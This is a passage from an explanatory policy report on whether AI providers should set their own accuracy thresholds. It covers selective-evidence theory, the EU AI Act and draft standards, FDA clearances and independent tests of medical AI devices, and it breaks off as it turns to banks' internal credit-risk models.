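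This result compares equal amounts of published evidence. A buyer who saw all ten tests could average them and do much better than one who saw only the best. The result also applies better to choosing among whole tests than to choosing among patients. Each patient's result is either right or wrong, so a provider could report only 80 patients whose cases its software got right. The provider of any product with 80 correct answers could do the same, so a buyer would learn almost nothing from the perfect score about the remaining cases. Di Tillio and Ottaviani's *Persuasion bias in science* uses a model with two outcomes to study clinical trials. When approving a bad treatment does enough harm, the evaluator loses if the researcher picks subjects who respond well or reports results selectively, but gains if the researcher only steers patients into the treatment group according to how well they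 would have done without it.

The buyer must also know how many tests the provider ran. In the 2018 version of their paper, Di Tillio and colleagues prove that uncertainty about this number always hurts the evaluator when the noise is Gumbel. With normal noise, an evaluator who can't tell whether the researcher chose from one observation or two often does better than with a randomly chosen observation, but not if the evaluator was already strongly inclined to approve. Even an evaluator who is unaware of the selection can gain from it when initially inclined to reject, because the extra approvals that result from inflated results then go to more good products than bad ones. A sceptical regulator is therefore safer with selected evidence than a hospital that already wants to buy.

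Real evaluators may not make the right allowance. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2019) tested the theory in an experiment. People playing the researcher selected evidence as predicted, but those playing the evaluator departed significantly from the predictions. The researcher always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample, whereas in theory this should sometimes have backfired. Medical trials suggest that the effect of manipulation can be large. Di Tillio and colleagues (2017) cite a finding that estimated treatment effects were as much as 41% larger in trials that did not properly conceal which treatment the next patient would receive.

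Even a correct allowance for repeated testing can be unfair to honest providers. The buyer in the example must demand 93% instead of 90% to bring the chance of a lucky pass after ten tests back to about 12%. This lowers the chance that a better product, with a true sensitivity of 92%, will pass from 82% to 45% if its provider runs one test and publishes it. If the provider also runs ten tests and publishes the best, the product is almost certain to pass. Di Tillio and colleagues describe such a "rat race". With Gumbel noise, the researcher gains nothing from the extra tests, pays for all of them, and would be better off if everyone knew that the researcher couldn't run them. An honest provider might therefore welcome an independent test.

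A provider with ten good test results has a reason to publish them all, and buyers may then suspect a rival that publishes only one. Economists call this process unravelling. It should work when buyers can confirm that a provider has published every result, for example because it had to register each test in advance.

However, banning the selection of favourable results can reduce the supply of evidence. Di Tillio and colleagues construct a case in which a researcher takes part if allowed to show only the better of two observations but stays away if required to show both, which leaves the evaluator worse off. A regulator can avoid this by making the test a condition of sale, and a demanding pass mark may usefully deter providers who know their product is weak. A voluntary scheme has to be attractive enough for providers to join.

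Repeat customers are a better check on a provider's choice of tests when they see many errors quickly. Suppose a provider advertises a sensitivity of 90% and the true figure is 85%. A bank with 20,000 frauds a month would expect the software to miss 2,000 and would find that it missed 3,000, since account holders report most frauds. A clinic with 20 melanomas a year would expect two misses and get three, which could easily be chance. It might also never learn of a patient whose cancer another hospital found later.

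Competitors have the strongest motive to expose a flattering test. They can do so if they can obtain the product and run it on the same data, and if a buyer is comparing the two products. The theory extends to opposing sides that both select. The University of Copenhagen's *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker* gives the example of lawyers who can each strike jurors from a trial. But a competitor gains little by attacking a practice it also follows, and a provider can keep competitors from checking its figures with a contract that forbids customers to share the software or publish test results.

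## The view that self-set thresholds are acceptable if disclosed and checked

A middle view is that organisations may set their own thresholds if they fix them before the test, explain their choices, declare the result to whoever relies on the system, and show their records to a regulator on request. Supporters can accept that no regulator could find the right threshold for every hospital, lender and employer, and also that a provider benefits when its system passes. Their view relies on providers choosing more carefully if outsiders can read and challenge their choices.

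The EU's AI Act is the main legal example. Its accuracy rules cover two groups of "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Annex I lists product safety laws, and AI in products covered by those laws, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk.

### From the test plan to the instructions

Article 9(8) requires the provider to test a system, before putting it on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. The Act does not define "probabilistic thresholds", but the term most naturally means an acceptance threshold expressed as a rate, such as "misses at most 5% of real cases", possibly with a required level of confidence.

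Fixing the threshold in advance stops a provider from seeing the results and then setting the threshold just below them, but it doesn't stop the provider from running ten tests and relying on the best one. Annex IV, which lists the technical documentation a provider must keep, partly addresses this by requiring all test reports, dated and signed. An authority that asks for the file should find the other nine reports, and the dates should show whether the threshold came first. But the provider compiles the file itself and doesn't have to register its threshold with anyone before testing.

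Article 15(1) of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout its life. Paragraph 2 tells the European Commission to work with bodies such as metrology authorities to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy, but it does not specify how much accuracy is enough. Paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to declare the system's levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics.

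Annex IV also requires the provider to explain in the technical documentation why its metrics are appropriate for the system, how it tested the system, and how accurate the system is, both overall and for particular groups of people. The annex is less explicit about justifying the threshold, although Article 9(8) requires the threshold to be appropriate too. Deployers may see less than the authorities do. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, notes that the instructions and the technical documentation may differ in how much detail they give about accuracy.

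For most Annex III uses, the provider assesses its own compliance without an outside certifier. Some biometric systems need an outside assessment, mainly when the provider hasn't fully applied official standards, and many medical devices need one under medical device law. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system in use.

Once the system is in use, people can hold the provider to the declared level. If a hospital buys software with a declared sensitivity of 95% and measures 85%, it has a specific complaint. National authorities can inspect the file, and they could in principle decide that a level was never appropriate even though the system meets it. Without an agreed benchmark, though, it will be much easier to show that a system falls short of its declared level than that the level was too low.

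None of these duties applies yet, so nobody can know how strictly authorities will read "appropriate". The duties were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III uses and August 2027 for Annex I products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, and gives the late preparation of standards as one reason for the changes. It also allows the Commission to limit some requirements for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well.

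### The European accuracy standard

Any numerical accuracy threshold under the Act will probably come from a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. According to Schnurr, the Commission asked for ways of checking particular kinds of AI system against "suitably defined levels" of accuracy, and defined accuracy broadly as a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for. Under that definition, speed could count as part of accuracy in a connected car, where a slow answer can cause a crash.

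The draft standard on accuracy has changed its number from prEN 18229-2 to prEN 18229-4. In February 2026, prEN 18229-2 covered accuracy and robustness, and its working group was about to send a final version to the Commission ahead of a public consultation, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). By July, a data sheet from Luxembourg, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), listed prEN 18229-2 as a standard on transparency. Accuracy now has its own document, prEN 18229-4, and the project page of the German standards body DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives its start date as 4 August 2026. DIN's page for prEN 18229-2 still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", above a summary about transparency, so anyone reading older guidance should check which document it refers to.

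The public summary of prEN 18229-4, on StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, doesn't include a numerical accuracy level. It describes "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" that are not specific to any sector. The drafts are confidential, so outsiders can't rule out that they contain a number, but a single figure would have to suit exam marking, credit scoring and border control. Schnurr thinks a general standard can rarely set precise thresholds well. Thresholds that are too strict block useful systems, while overly lenient ones fail to protect people.

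*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) identifies a similar gap in the planned standards on robustness, a system's ability to keep performing when conditions change. The Commission recognises in its request that providers need a range of technical options suited to a system's purpose, but the planned standards aren't yet that detailed. The paper proposes a layered framework so that standards can account for the use, the data and the model.

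An accuracy standard that prescribed only a procedure would weaken the middle view, because a provider could follow every step, choose a low threshold and still claim the presumption of compliance. The Commission can write common specifications itself where no suitable standard exists. If it included numerical thresholds in them, the Act would move towards independent threshold-setting.

Other standards are further along. ETUC reported that a draft on quality management failed its first vote and drew 1,288 comments. A revised version, which governs how a provider organises its work, took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

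### Spain's advice and a proposed minimum

While providers wait for the standards, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, offers them a non-binding guide (AESIA, 2025). It lets providers choose their metrics, which should fit the system's purpose and the risks they have identified. Much of the guide is about measuring honestly. Test cases should be representative, should not overlap with the training data and should not be used to tune the system. Providers should also compare their system with suitable baseline models, not only with a trivial one that always gives the most common answer.

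In one of the guide's examples, a provider is building software that sorts complaints into genuine and false, and has identified a risk that the software will treat a genuine complaint as false. The provider chooses AUC as one of its metrics. The guide explains the two ends of the AUC scale but gives no value that would be good enough.

The AUC also doesn't measure how many genuine complaints the software rejects at a given cut-off. Suppose 9,500 out of 10,000 complaints are genuine. One cut-off might wrongly flag 2% of the genuine ones, or 190 people, and another 10%, or 950. The AUC is the same for both cut-offs. A provider that declared only this figure would be truthful but would reveal little about the risk it had itself identified.

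Schnurr proposes a minimum for what counts as "appropriate" accuracy. He wrote the proposal for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that gave the project support or input, though according to the paper they bear no responsibility for its contents. Schnurr starts from a recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which links appropriate accuracy to a system's purpose and to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". He infers that an AI system should be at least as accurate as the average human doing the same task. If a conventional technical system in common use is more accurate than humans, the AI should match that system instead.

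The accuracy of rival AI systems would raise the minimum only once it had lasted for a reasonable time and was no longer exceptional. Otherwise a single outstanding product could make all its competitors unlawful. A provider that met the minimum would be presumed to comply. One that fell short could still sell its system if it proved that the benefits to society outweighed the risks. For new tasks with nothing to compare against, Schnurr suggests asking case by case whether the system is accurate enough to avoid putting its users at risk.

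He considers requiring AI to do better than humans to make up for added risks, such as being harder to understand. He decides against it, partly because such different risks and benefits don't simply cancel out.

This minimum would exclude some clearly bad systems without a regulator having to invent a number, but it needs an agreed measure of accuracy. In the skin cancer trial described earlier, DERM at the trial setting had higher plain accuracy than the dermatologists but lower sensitivity, so whether it passes depends on the metric. Schnurr would have providers use the criteria most relevant to the system's risks, which for skin cancer probably means sensitivity. He also suggests common metrics and standardised test sets for each field. If providers had to use them, they would lose much of their freedom to choose a test that makes their system look good.

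### Reasonableness and civic legitimacy

Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino draw on negligence law and medical device regulation in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Cambridge University Press, 2023). They thought the Commission's original draft, which required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", was unworkable, especially if read narrowly, because a provider can almost always reduce a risk a little further by spending more or abandoning the product. They preferred the European Parliament's draft, which asked whether the remaining risk could reasonably be judged acceptable.

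Broadly, a court deciding a negligence case weighs how likely and how serious a harm was against the burden of preventing it. Suppose better training data would avoid 30 missed diagnoses a year, each doing £20,000 of harm, for a total benefit of £600,000 a year. A provider would be acting unreasonably if it refused to spend £100,000 a year on the data, but not if it refused to spend £5 million. The calculation counts the harm to patients as well as the provider's own costs.

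Someone still has to decide that a missed diagnosis counts for £20,000. Fraser and Bello y Villarino therefore argue that judgements about acceptable risk need civic legitimacy, which requires detailed guidance or involvement from regulators and meaningful input from the people affected. A provider could still make the judgement, but the people who bear the errors would influence it, which answers part of the case for independent threshold-setting.

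The final Act only partly meets these conditions. Article 9(5) requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", but it omits the word "reasonably" and doesn't specify who judges. In practice the provider does, because it runs the risk management process. A recital encourages providers to explain their choices and, when relevant, to involve experts and outside stakeholders. A company could therefore sell hiring software without asking any job applicants how many good candidates it would be acceptable to reject wrongly.

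### When the declared number is low or badly chosen

The main objection to the middle view is that a provider can meet its declared level by declaring a low one. Suppose a system's true sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches, is 90%, and an authority checks it on 200 new real cases. The table shows how often the measured sensitivity would fall below the declared figure.

| Declared sensitivity | Chance that the check falls short |
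|---|---|
| 92% | 79% |
| 90% | 44% |
| 87% | 7% |
| 85% | 1% |

A provider that declares its system's exact accuracy has a 44% chance of appearing to fall short, while one that declares 85% has almost no such risk. An authority can allow for chance by using the confidence interval, and a small margin is sensible anyway. But if authorities punish only shortfalls, providers have a reason to declare lower accuracy and no reason to build a better system.

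Competition encourages developers to set higher thresholds, because buyers prefer higher accuracy figures. But this incentive is weak when errors mostly affect people other than the buyer. An employer choosing a CV filter, for example, may care more about price than accuracy.

Schnurr wants deployers to report problems to the provider, and the provider to update the instructions for everyone. This would keep buyers informed, but a provider could also respond to poor results by lowering the declared accuracy level instead of improving the software. If an authority noticed the change, it could object that Article 15 requires consistent performance.

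Supporters of the middle view can reply that disclosing a low figure lets buyers refuse it, journalists quote it and authorities challenge it. For many Annex III uses, though not policing or migration, the Act also puts the instructions into a public database. But a reader who sees one metric from one test set can't tell how the system would have scored on another metric or other patients. To make a difference, reviewers need access to the data, the skill to rerun the test and enough authority to force a change, a combination that bank supervisors have called "effective challenge".

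### Three questions that divide the views

This view depends partly on whether organisations bias the results when they set their own thresholds. If providers choose metrics, test sets and thresholds much as a disinterested tester would, deployers can rely on the published figures and an independent tester would add little. If their choices favour a pass, disclosure will help only when readers can see the alternatives that the provider rejected. A provider's financial interest isn't enough to establish bias without evidence that it changed the result, or that a different test of the same system gave a noticeably worse one.

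The case for letting deployers choose their own cut-offs depends on whether they consider harm to other people. A deployer that raises its cut-off to save staff time may miss more real cases, even if the provider measured the software honestly. But raising the cut-off doesn't prove that a deployer ignored other people, because a hospital may do so to spare patients unnecessary procedures.

Proof that self-set thresholds are biased wouldn't be enough to justify having an outside body set them instead. An outside body might choose an unsuitable test, miss local differences in prevalence or keep an old threshold long after conditions had changed. The fair comparison is between the harm from its mistakes and the harm from the mistakes organisations make when they set their own thresholds.

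## What US medical device clearances show about chosen tests

Medical devices are a good place to look for flattering tests because providers' results can be compared with those of outsiders. Before selling most AI devices in the United States, a provider must send its test results to the FDA, which usually publishes a summary of the evidence when it allows the product to be sold. Outsiders have also tested some of these products on their own patients.

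### How the FDA clears a device

Most AI devices fall into class II, the FDA's moderate-risk category, and reach the market through the 510(k) route. The provider names a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate, and argues that its own product is "substantially equivalent" to it. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not make the new product less safe or effective.

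A device with no suitable predicate can go through De Novo review, in which the provider must demonstrate safety and effectiveness without relying on an earlier product. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. Of the 691 AI devices the FDA had authorised by July 2023, 668 took the 510(k) route, 20 went through De Novo review and three had premarket approval.

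Buyers may read too much into a 510(k) clearance. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of software that assesses plaque in the heart's arteries, concludes that clearance certifies equivalence to a predicate (an earlier device), but not that patients benefit or that two current products would give comparable results. The predicate may itself have been cleared as equivalent to an even older device, so a chain of clearances can rest on one product that had little testing.

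The special controls, which are binding conditions that the FDA attaches to each type of class II device, come closest to setting an acceptance threshold. One set covers "medical image analyzers", software that marks suspicious areas of a scan for a clinician to check. The provider must describe its "pre-specified" test methods and its test data, and the results must show that clinicians read scans better with the software than without it. The provider must also use "appropriate diagnostic accuracy measures". The rule's examples include sensitivity, specificity and predictive value. The test set must have enough cases from important groups of patients.

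The rule doesn't specify which measure has to improve, or by how much, whereas the FDA's order on skin cancer aids sets a minimum of 90% sensitivity. The provider proposes the metric, collects the test set and suggests what result would count as success, and FDA reviewers decide whether they are satisfied. According to the American College of Radiology's account of a petition to the FDA, the agency commonly recommends a study in which several clinicians read the same scans with and without the software, but the regulations don't explicitly require one. Providers can also discuss their plans with FDA staff before they apply, so the threshold is partly set by the provider and partly negotiated.

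### One clearance in numbers

Overjet makes software that looks for dark patches around the tips of tooth roots on dental X-rays, which can be a sign of infection. The FDA cleared it in September 2023, after 104 days. Innolitics reproduces the clearance letter and summary in its database. Overjet named two dental products as predicates. The main technical difference from the first was that the older product drew a box around a patch, while Overjet's software traced the patch's outline. The summary contains no accuracy figures for either predicate, so a dentist can't use it to tell which of the three products is most accurate.

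In the main test, 19 dentists read 379 X-rays. Three root-canal specialists had agreed that 190 of the X-rays showed at least one patch and 189 showed none. Each dentist read every X-ray twice, once with the software's markings and once without, four weeks apart to make the images harder to remember.

| Measure | Average change with the software | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AUC (primary endpoint) | +0.048 | 0.030 to 0.066 |
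| Sensitivity | +13.6 points | 11.0 to 16.5 |
| Specificity | −7.1 points (83.2% to 76.1%) | −9.9 to −4.2 |

The primary endpoint is the measure that decides whether a study has succeeded. Here it was AUC, and the study clearly succeeded. Dentists using the software caught more diseased teeth but also raised more false alarms. Whether they were right more often overall depends on what share of X-rays show disease. The next table applies the study's changes in sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 X-rays, assuming the changes would be the same in a dental practice.

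| Share of X-rays with disease | Extra cases found | Extra false alarms | Change in plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test | 68 | 36 | +3 points |
| 20% | 27 | 57 | −3 points |
| 10% | 14 | 64 | −5 points |

Below a prevalence of about 34%, dentists using the software would make more mistakes in total than dentists without it. The software might still be worth using. At 10% prevalence, it adds nearly five false alarms for each extra infection it helps dentists find, so a dentist who thinks a missed infection is ten times as bad as a false alarm should want it.

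Overjet had an ordinary reason to use a test set in which half the X-rays showed disease. At 10% prevalence, it would have needed 1,900 X-rays to include 190 diseased ones, and the 19 dentists would have had to make about 72,000 readings instead of 14,400. The high share of diseased X-rays didn't inflate the headline result, the AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on prevalence. Overjet also published the fall in specificity, which the AUC alone would not have shown.

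Overjet also tested the software without a dentist using it. Sensitivity was 88% when the company counted X-rays and 66.4% when it counted individual patches. An X-ray can show several patches, so the software can flag the image while missing some of them. Specificity ranged from 79.3% to 89.1% across four makes of X-ray sensor, although the lowest and highest figures have overlapping confidence intervals.

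The summary omits how Overjet selected X-rays from the clinics that supplied them, how many images it used for training, and the minimum rise in AUC needed to pass. Without these details, readers cannot rule out that Overjet chose a favourable test, though nothing in the published figures suggests it did.

### What the summaries leave out

Overjet's summary is fuller than most. Researchers who read the public summaries for all 691 devices found that 46.7% of them gave no study design. Only 24.0% reported sensitivity, 22.0% specificity and 6.2% positive predictive value. Thirty-one summaries, or 4.5%, described the demographics of the people in the test.

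Some of these gaps in reporting are justified. For example, the FDA's list includes PET scanners that use AI to help process the image, and these have no single sensitivity for a disease. The figures also cover clearances going back to 1995, and reporting has improved in some respects. Test data was available online for 28.4% of devices cleared from 2021 onwards, compared with 1.6% of earlier ones, but the share with a related peer-reviewed publication fell from 43.7% to 31.9%.

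The researchers report that six devices, or 1.6%, had data from randomised clinical trials, but that percentage is based on only the 368 devices whose summaries gave a study design. Out of all 691 devices, it is 0.9%. Their 7.7% figure for prospective studies, which collect data after the study has been planned, is based on all 691, so the two percentages aren't comparable.

In a newer and larger count, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked at every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 to a registered trial. Of those 34, twelve had posted results, and three had a trial whose main measure was something that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or a return to hospital. They found a trial for three of the 1,059 radiology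 devices.

These are minimum counts, because the researchers found trials by searching FDA summary pages for registration numbers. They missed any trial whose number the provider left out, couldn't open every summary, and didn't look systematically for unregistered studies. The label "prospective" is also slightly inaccurate, since they classify four of the 34 trials as retrospective. The title would be more accurate if it referred to three devices with a traceable trial of patient outcomes.

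How many devices have been tested depends on what counts as a test. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 505 of 903 devices, or 56%, had some kind of clinical performance study. They took their list from an earlier analysis, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*. Most cleared devices have probably been tested on patient data in some way, but very few have a registered trial that an outsider can trace.

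Abulibdeh and colleagues describe the drop from 34 registered trials to 12 with posted results as selective reporting, but their data can't establish that. A trial may have no posted results because the provider disliked them or because the trial hasn't finished. To find out, someone would have to obtain the unposted results and check whether they were worse than the posted ones.

Their evidence about the choice of metric is better. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and in 28 of the 34 the main measure was accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health. Accuracy is quicker and cheaper to measure than survival, and a device can improve accuracy without helping anybody, for instance by finding disease that doctors would have caught in time anyway. This choice does favour providers, but the FDA's rule for image analysers also encourages it, since it calls for measures of accuracy and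 doesn't mention patient outcomes.

### What FDA reviewers see

Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of published evidence doesn't necessarily mean weak oversight, because the FDA has information that the public doesn't. A dispute in 2026 gave a rare view of its reviews. Harrison.ai, a radiology software company, wanted the agency to exempt several types of radiology AI from 510(k) review. FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption From Premarket Notification* (2025) announced the request. A provider that already had one clearance could have launched similar products without applying again, as long as it monitored them after sale. It would have decided how much monitoring each product needed, based on the product's risks. Providers would also have set the threshold for exempted products themselves instead of negotiating it.

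More than 45 comments arrived before the February deadline, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. Most opposed the exemption. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that it would let entirely new products into hospitals without review while prospective trials of AI devices were scarce. The FDA refused the request on 1 April.

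The refusal letter is the best available evidence of what happens between an application and a clearance. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports that the agency looked back over several years of clearances for one type of software that helps radiologists detect or diagnose disease. Reviewers had put every one of those applications on hold, each time partly because of problems with the test methods or results. Many of the providers had previously won clearance for similar software.

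All of these applications eventually succeeded, but every provider in the group first had to answer objections to its testing. Without FDA review, these providers would have relied on tests that the agency's reviewers thought inadequate. The tests in the public summaries may therefore be sounder than the ones providers first submitted, which supports outside review. The letter is weaker evidence that providers tilt their tests in their own favour, because a reviewer might object to a test that leaves out difficult patients, but might equally object to one with too few cases from a particular scanner. The example also covers only one type of software, and the FDA chose it to defend its own role.

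The petition had also argued that radiologists would readily notice if a product became less safe or effective. The FDA replied that a clinician often doesn't know a patient's true condition when the software gives its answer. If software flags a suspicious area on a screening mammogram, a doctor can't be sure the software is right without a biopsy. In such cases, repeat customers are a weak check on exaggerated claims.

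### When outsiders run the test

Checking whether providers' figures overstate their products' accuracy requires independent tests of the same products. In a well-known 2021 test, Aaron Lee, an eye specialist at the University of Washington, and colleagues ran seven programs from five companies on the same set of eye photographs. The programs screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. HealthDay (2021) reports that the test used 311,604 images from 23,724 American veterans, and that sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9%. Differences in the difficulty of the test set can't explain this range, because all seven programs were tested on the same patients.

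The University of Washington's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently* found that five companies' programs for detecting the disease didn't perform as well as the companies claimed. The study is now old, and three of the companies were in China, Portugal and France, so it is better evidence about providers' claims in general than about the FDA's reviews.

Providers sometimes put their systems through a demanding test. In 2018, IDx-DR, a retinopathy program from a company outside those five, became the first to win De Novo clearance for detecting the disease without a doctor's involvement. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* describes its main trial, which enrolled 900 people at 10 primary care sites, the kind of clinic where the program would be used. Sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%.

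More recently, *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* (Husarek, Fuchss and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 44 studies of software that looks for broken bones on CT scans. It separated tests on internal data, which came from the research team or hospital that developed the software, from tests on data collected elsewhere.

| Type of test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
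|---|---|---|
| Internal data | 94% | 91% |
| External data | 85% | 92% |
| Commercial products (range across products) | 68% to 80% | 87% to 97% |

When software is tested on external rather than internal data, the share of fractures it misses rises from 6% to 15%, while false alarms barely change. Based on these figures, a developer that tests its software on scans from its own hospital will tend to get better results than its customers do. This can happen without the developer intending it, because software adapts to the scanners and patients it is trained on, and data from the developer's own hospital are the easiest to obtain.

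The comparison has several weaknesses. The internal and external results come from different programs, so the table doesn't show any one program getting worse. The confidence intervals for sensitivity overlap slightly, and Husarek and colleagues didn't test whether the difference was statistically significant. They also counted every test of a commercial product as external, so the internal figure comes from research software and doesn't reflect the accuracy that companies advertise. Commercial products might have scored lower because outsiders tested them on harder fractures. When a publication covered several programs, they included only the most accurate one, which will have raised some of the pooled results in the same way that a provider raises its reported accuracy by publishing its best test.

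Even if testing were perfectly honest, some of the products the FDA clears for doing well in a test would have done well partly by luck, and their scores would tend to fall when somebody repeated it. A fair estimate of favourable selection would have to subtract this effect and that of any difference between the patients, which none of these studies does.

Some products do well in outside tests. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* describes several such tests of one program that looks for blood clots in the lungs on scans taken for other reasons. In three of them, sensitivity was 82.5%, 90.7% and 95.5%, and specificity was at least 99.6%. The lowest sensitivity comes from a hospital data set in which only about 40 of 3,003 scans showed a clot. With so few, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 68% to 91%, so chance could account for much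 of the difference between the three sensitivities. In the other two tests, the program found 59 and 25 clots that the original radiologists hadn't reported.

Other outside tests are less encouraging but harder to interpret. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compares one commercial program's output with radiologists' reports on small lung growths. The two completely disagreed in 52.3% of cases and partly disagreed in another 31.7%. Because the comparison also covers each growth's size and density, and the reports used as the correct answer can be wrong, these figures don't measure sensitivity or specificity. A provider could truthfully advertise 90% sensitivity for finding growths even if its program disagreed with radiologists this often.

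Based on these tests, a hospital can reasonably expect a product to be less accurate than its developer's own data suggest, and expect large differences between products that claim to do the same job. The tests are not enough to estimate how much of the shortfall comes from providers choosing favourable tests.

### Recalls and missing studies

If companies with weak products tended to avoid clinical studies or leave them unpublished, devices without a published study should be recalled more often. Ren and colleagues checked whether they were. By August 2024, companies had recalled 43 of the 903 devices.

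| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a study were three times as likely to be recalled, though most of that difference may have other causes. Products that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone, since a scanner can also have a faulty motor or battery. After adjusting for this and other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems had a 4.9% chance of being recalled within a year without a study and a 3.7% chance with one. The uncertainty ranges for the two estimates overlap almost completely.

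Ren and colleagues nevertheless conclude that devices with missing study information had a higher risk of recall. The estimated hazard ratio is 1.39, meaning that at any given time such a device was 39% more likely to be recalled than one with a study. The 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1, or no difference in risk. They had decided to treat an 80% probability of higher risk as sufficient evidence. They could not have drawn this conclusion under a more common standard, which requires the 95% interval to exclude 1.

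Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) studied the same link in 950 devices in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Citing that study, Abulibdeh and colleagues report that about 6% of the devices had recalls, and nearly half of the recalls came within a year of clearance. Such early recalls suggest that testing before sale missed something, but the provider had not necessarily measured accuracy on a favourable set of patients.

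Recalls are a poor way to detect exaggerated accuracy, because low accuracy doesn't make a program break down and so may never prompt a recall. Of the 691 devices in the group, 40 were recalled, one of them for low sensitivity. Others were recalled for short battery life, misplaced lubricating grease or a scanner loud enough to threaten patients' hearing.

### FDA policy in 2026

The FDA refused the exemption and kept its review of image-reading AI. It instead pointed providers to predetermined change control plans, described in its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A provider states in its application which software changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA agrees to the plan, the provider can make those changes without a new application. The provider still proposes the tests and the pass marks, but it must commit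 to them before it knows how the new version performs.

The FDA has loosened its oversight of some other clinical software. Since 2016, US law has excluded some software that supports clinicians' decisions from the definition of a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that this exclusion doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so a product like Overjet's still needs clearance. For other decision-support software, the FDA's previous guidance meant that a tool could count as a device because it gave a clinician a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Under guidance revised on 6 January 2026, the FDA won't enforce its device rules against such a tool if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support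 (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). When a tool goes unreviewed for this reason, its provider doesn't have to show the FDA its test before sale, and the buyer has no public summary to read.

A day later, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* notes. The agency still hasn't finalized its draft guidance on what providers of AI devices should submit and how they should manage their products over time, and has put the final version on the lower-priority B-list of its publishing agenda. Abulibdeh and colleagues instead want the agency to make providers register prospective trials before clearance. Public registration would let outsiders count the trials behind a published result, which they can't do from a clearance summary.

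The next decision concerns generative AI, which produces text or images instead of a score. In a discussion paper published in August, the FDA (2026) asked how it should evaluate such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. If a program writes a report on a chest scan, someone has to decide whether a wrong measurement, an omitted finding or a misleading phrase counts as an error, and how serious each one is. Unless the FDA decides this itself, providers will have more freedom to choose a favourable metric than they have with software that gives a yes-or-no result.

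## Banks that validate their own credit risk models

In the medical device studies, providers and outsiders mostly tested software on different patients, so it is hard to tell whether their results differ because a test was slanted or because some patients were harder to assess. Bank loans allow a cleaner comparison because several banks often lend to the same firm. Each bank estimates the chance that the firm will default, and regulators collect the estimates. Regulators also let many large banks use these estimates to calculate how much of their lending they must fund with shareholders' money. A bank that builds its own model is both provider and deployer, and it gains when the estimates are low.

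### How a default estimate sets a bank's capital

A bank funds its loans partly with money it owes, such as deposits, and partly with capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. Regulators require a minimum amount of capital because a bank's failure also hurts depositors, taxpayers and other banks. Banks usually prefer to hold less capital, partly because tax rules and deposit insurance favour debt.

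Under Basel II, an international agreement that Germany put into effect in 2007, the minimum for a loan is

capital = 8% × risk weight × loan amount

Under the standard approach, an unsecured loan to a company with no credit rating has a risk weight of 100%, so the bank must hold €8 million of capital against a €100 million loan. Under the internal ratings-based approach, a formula calculates the risk weight from the bank's own estimates. The main one is the probability of default (PD), the chance that the borrower will default within a year. In the simpler version, regulators set the other inputs, such as the share of a loan that the bank loses in a default. In the advanced version, the bank estimates those too.

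The table shows the capital needed for a €100 million unsecured loan under the simpler version, based on figures in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021).

| Estimated PD | Risk weight | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 24% | €1.9 million |
| 0.38% | 65% | €5.2 million |
| 0.54% | 76% | €6.1 million |
| Any (standard approach) | 100% | €8.0 million |

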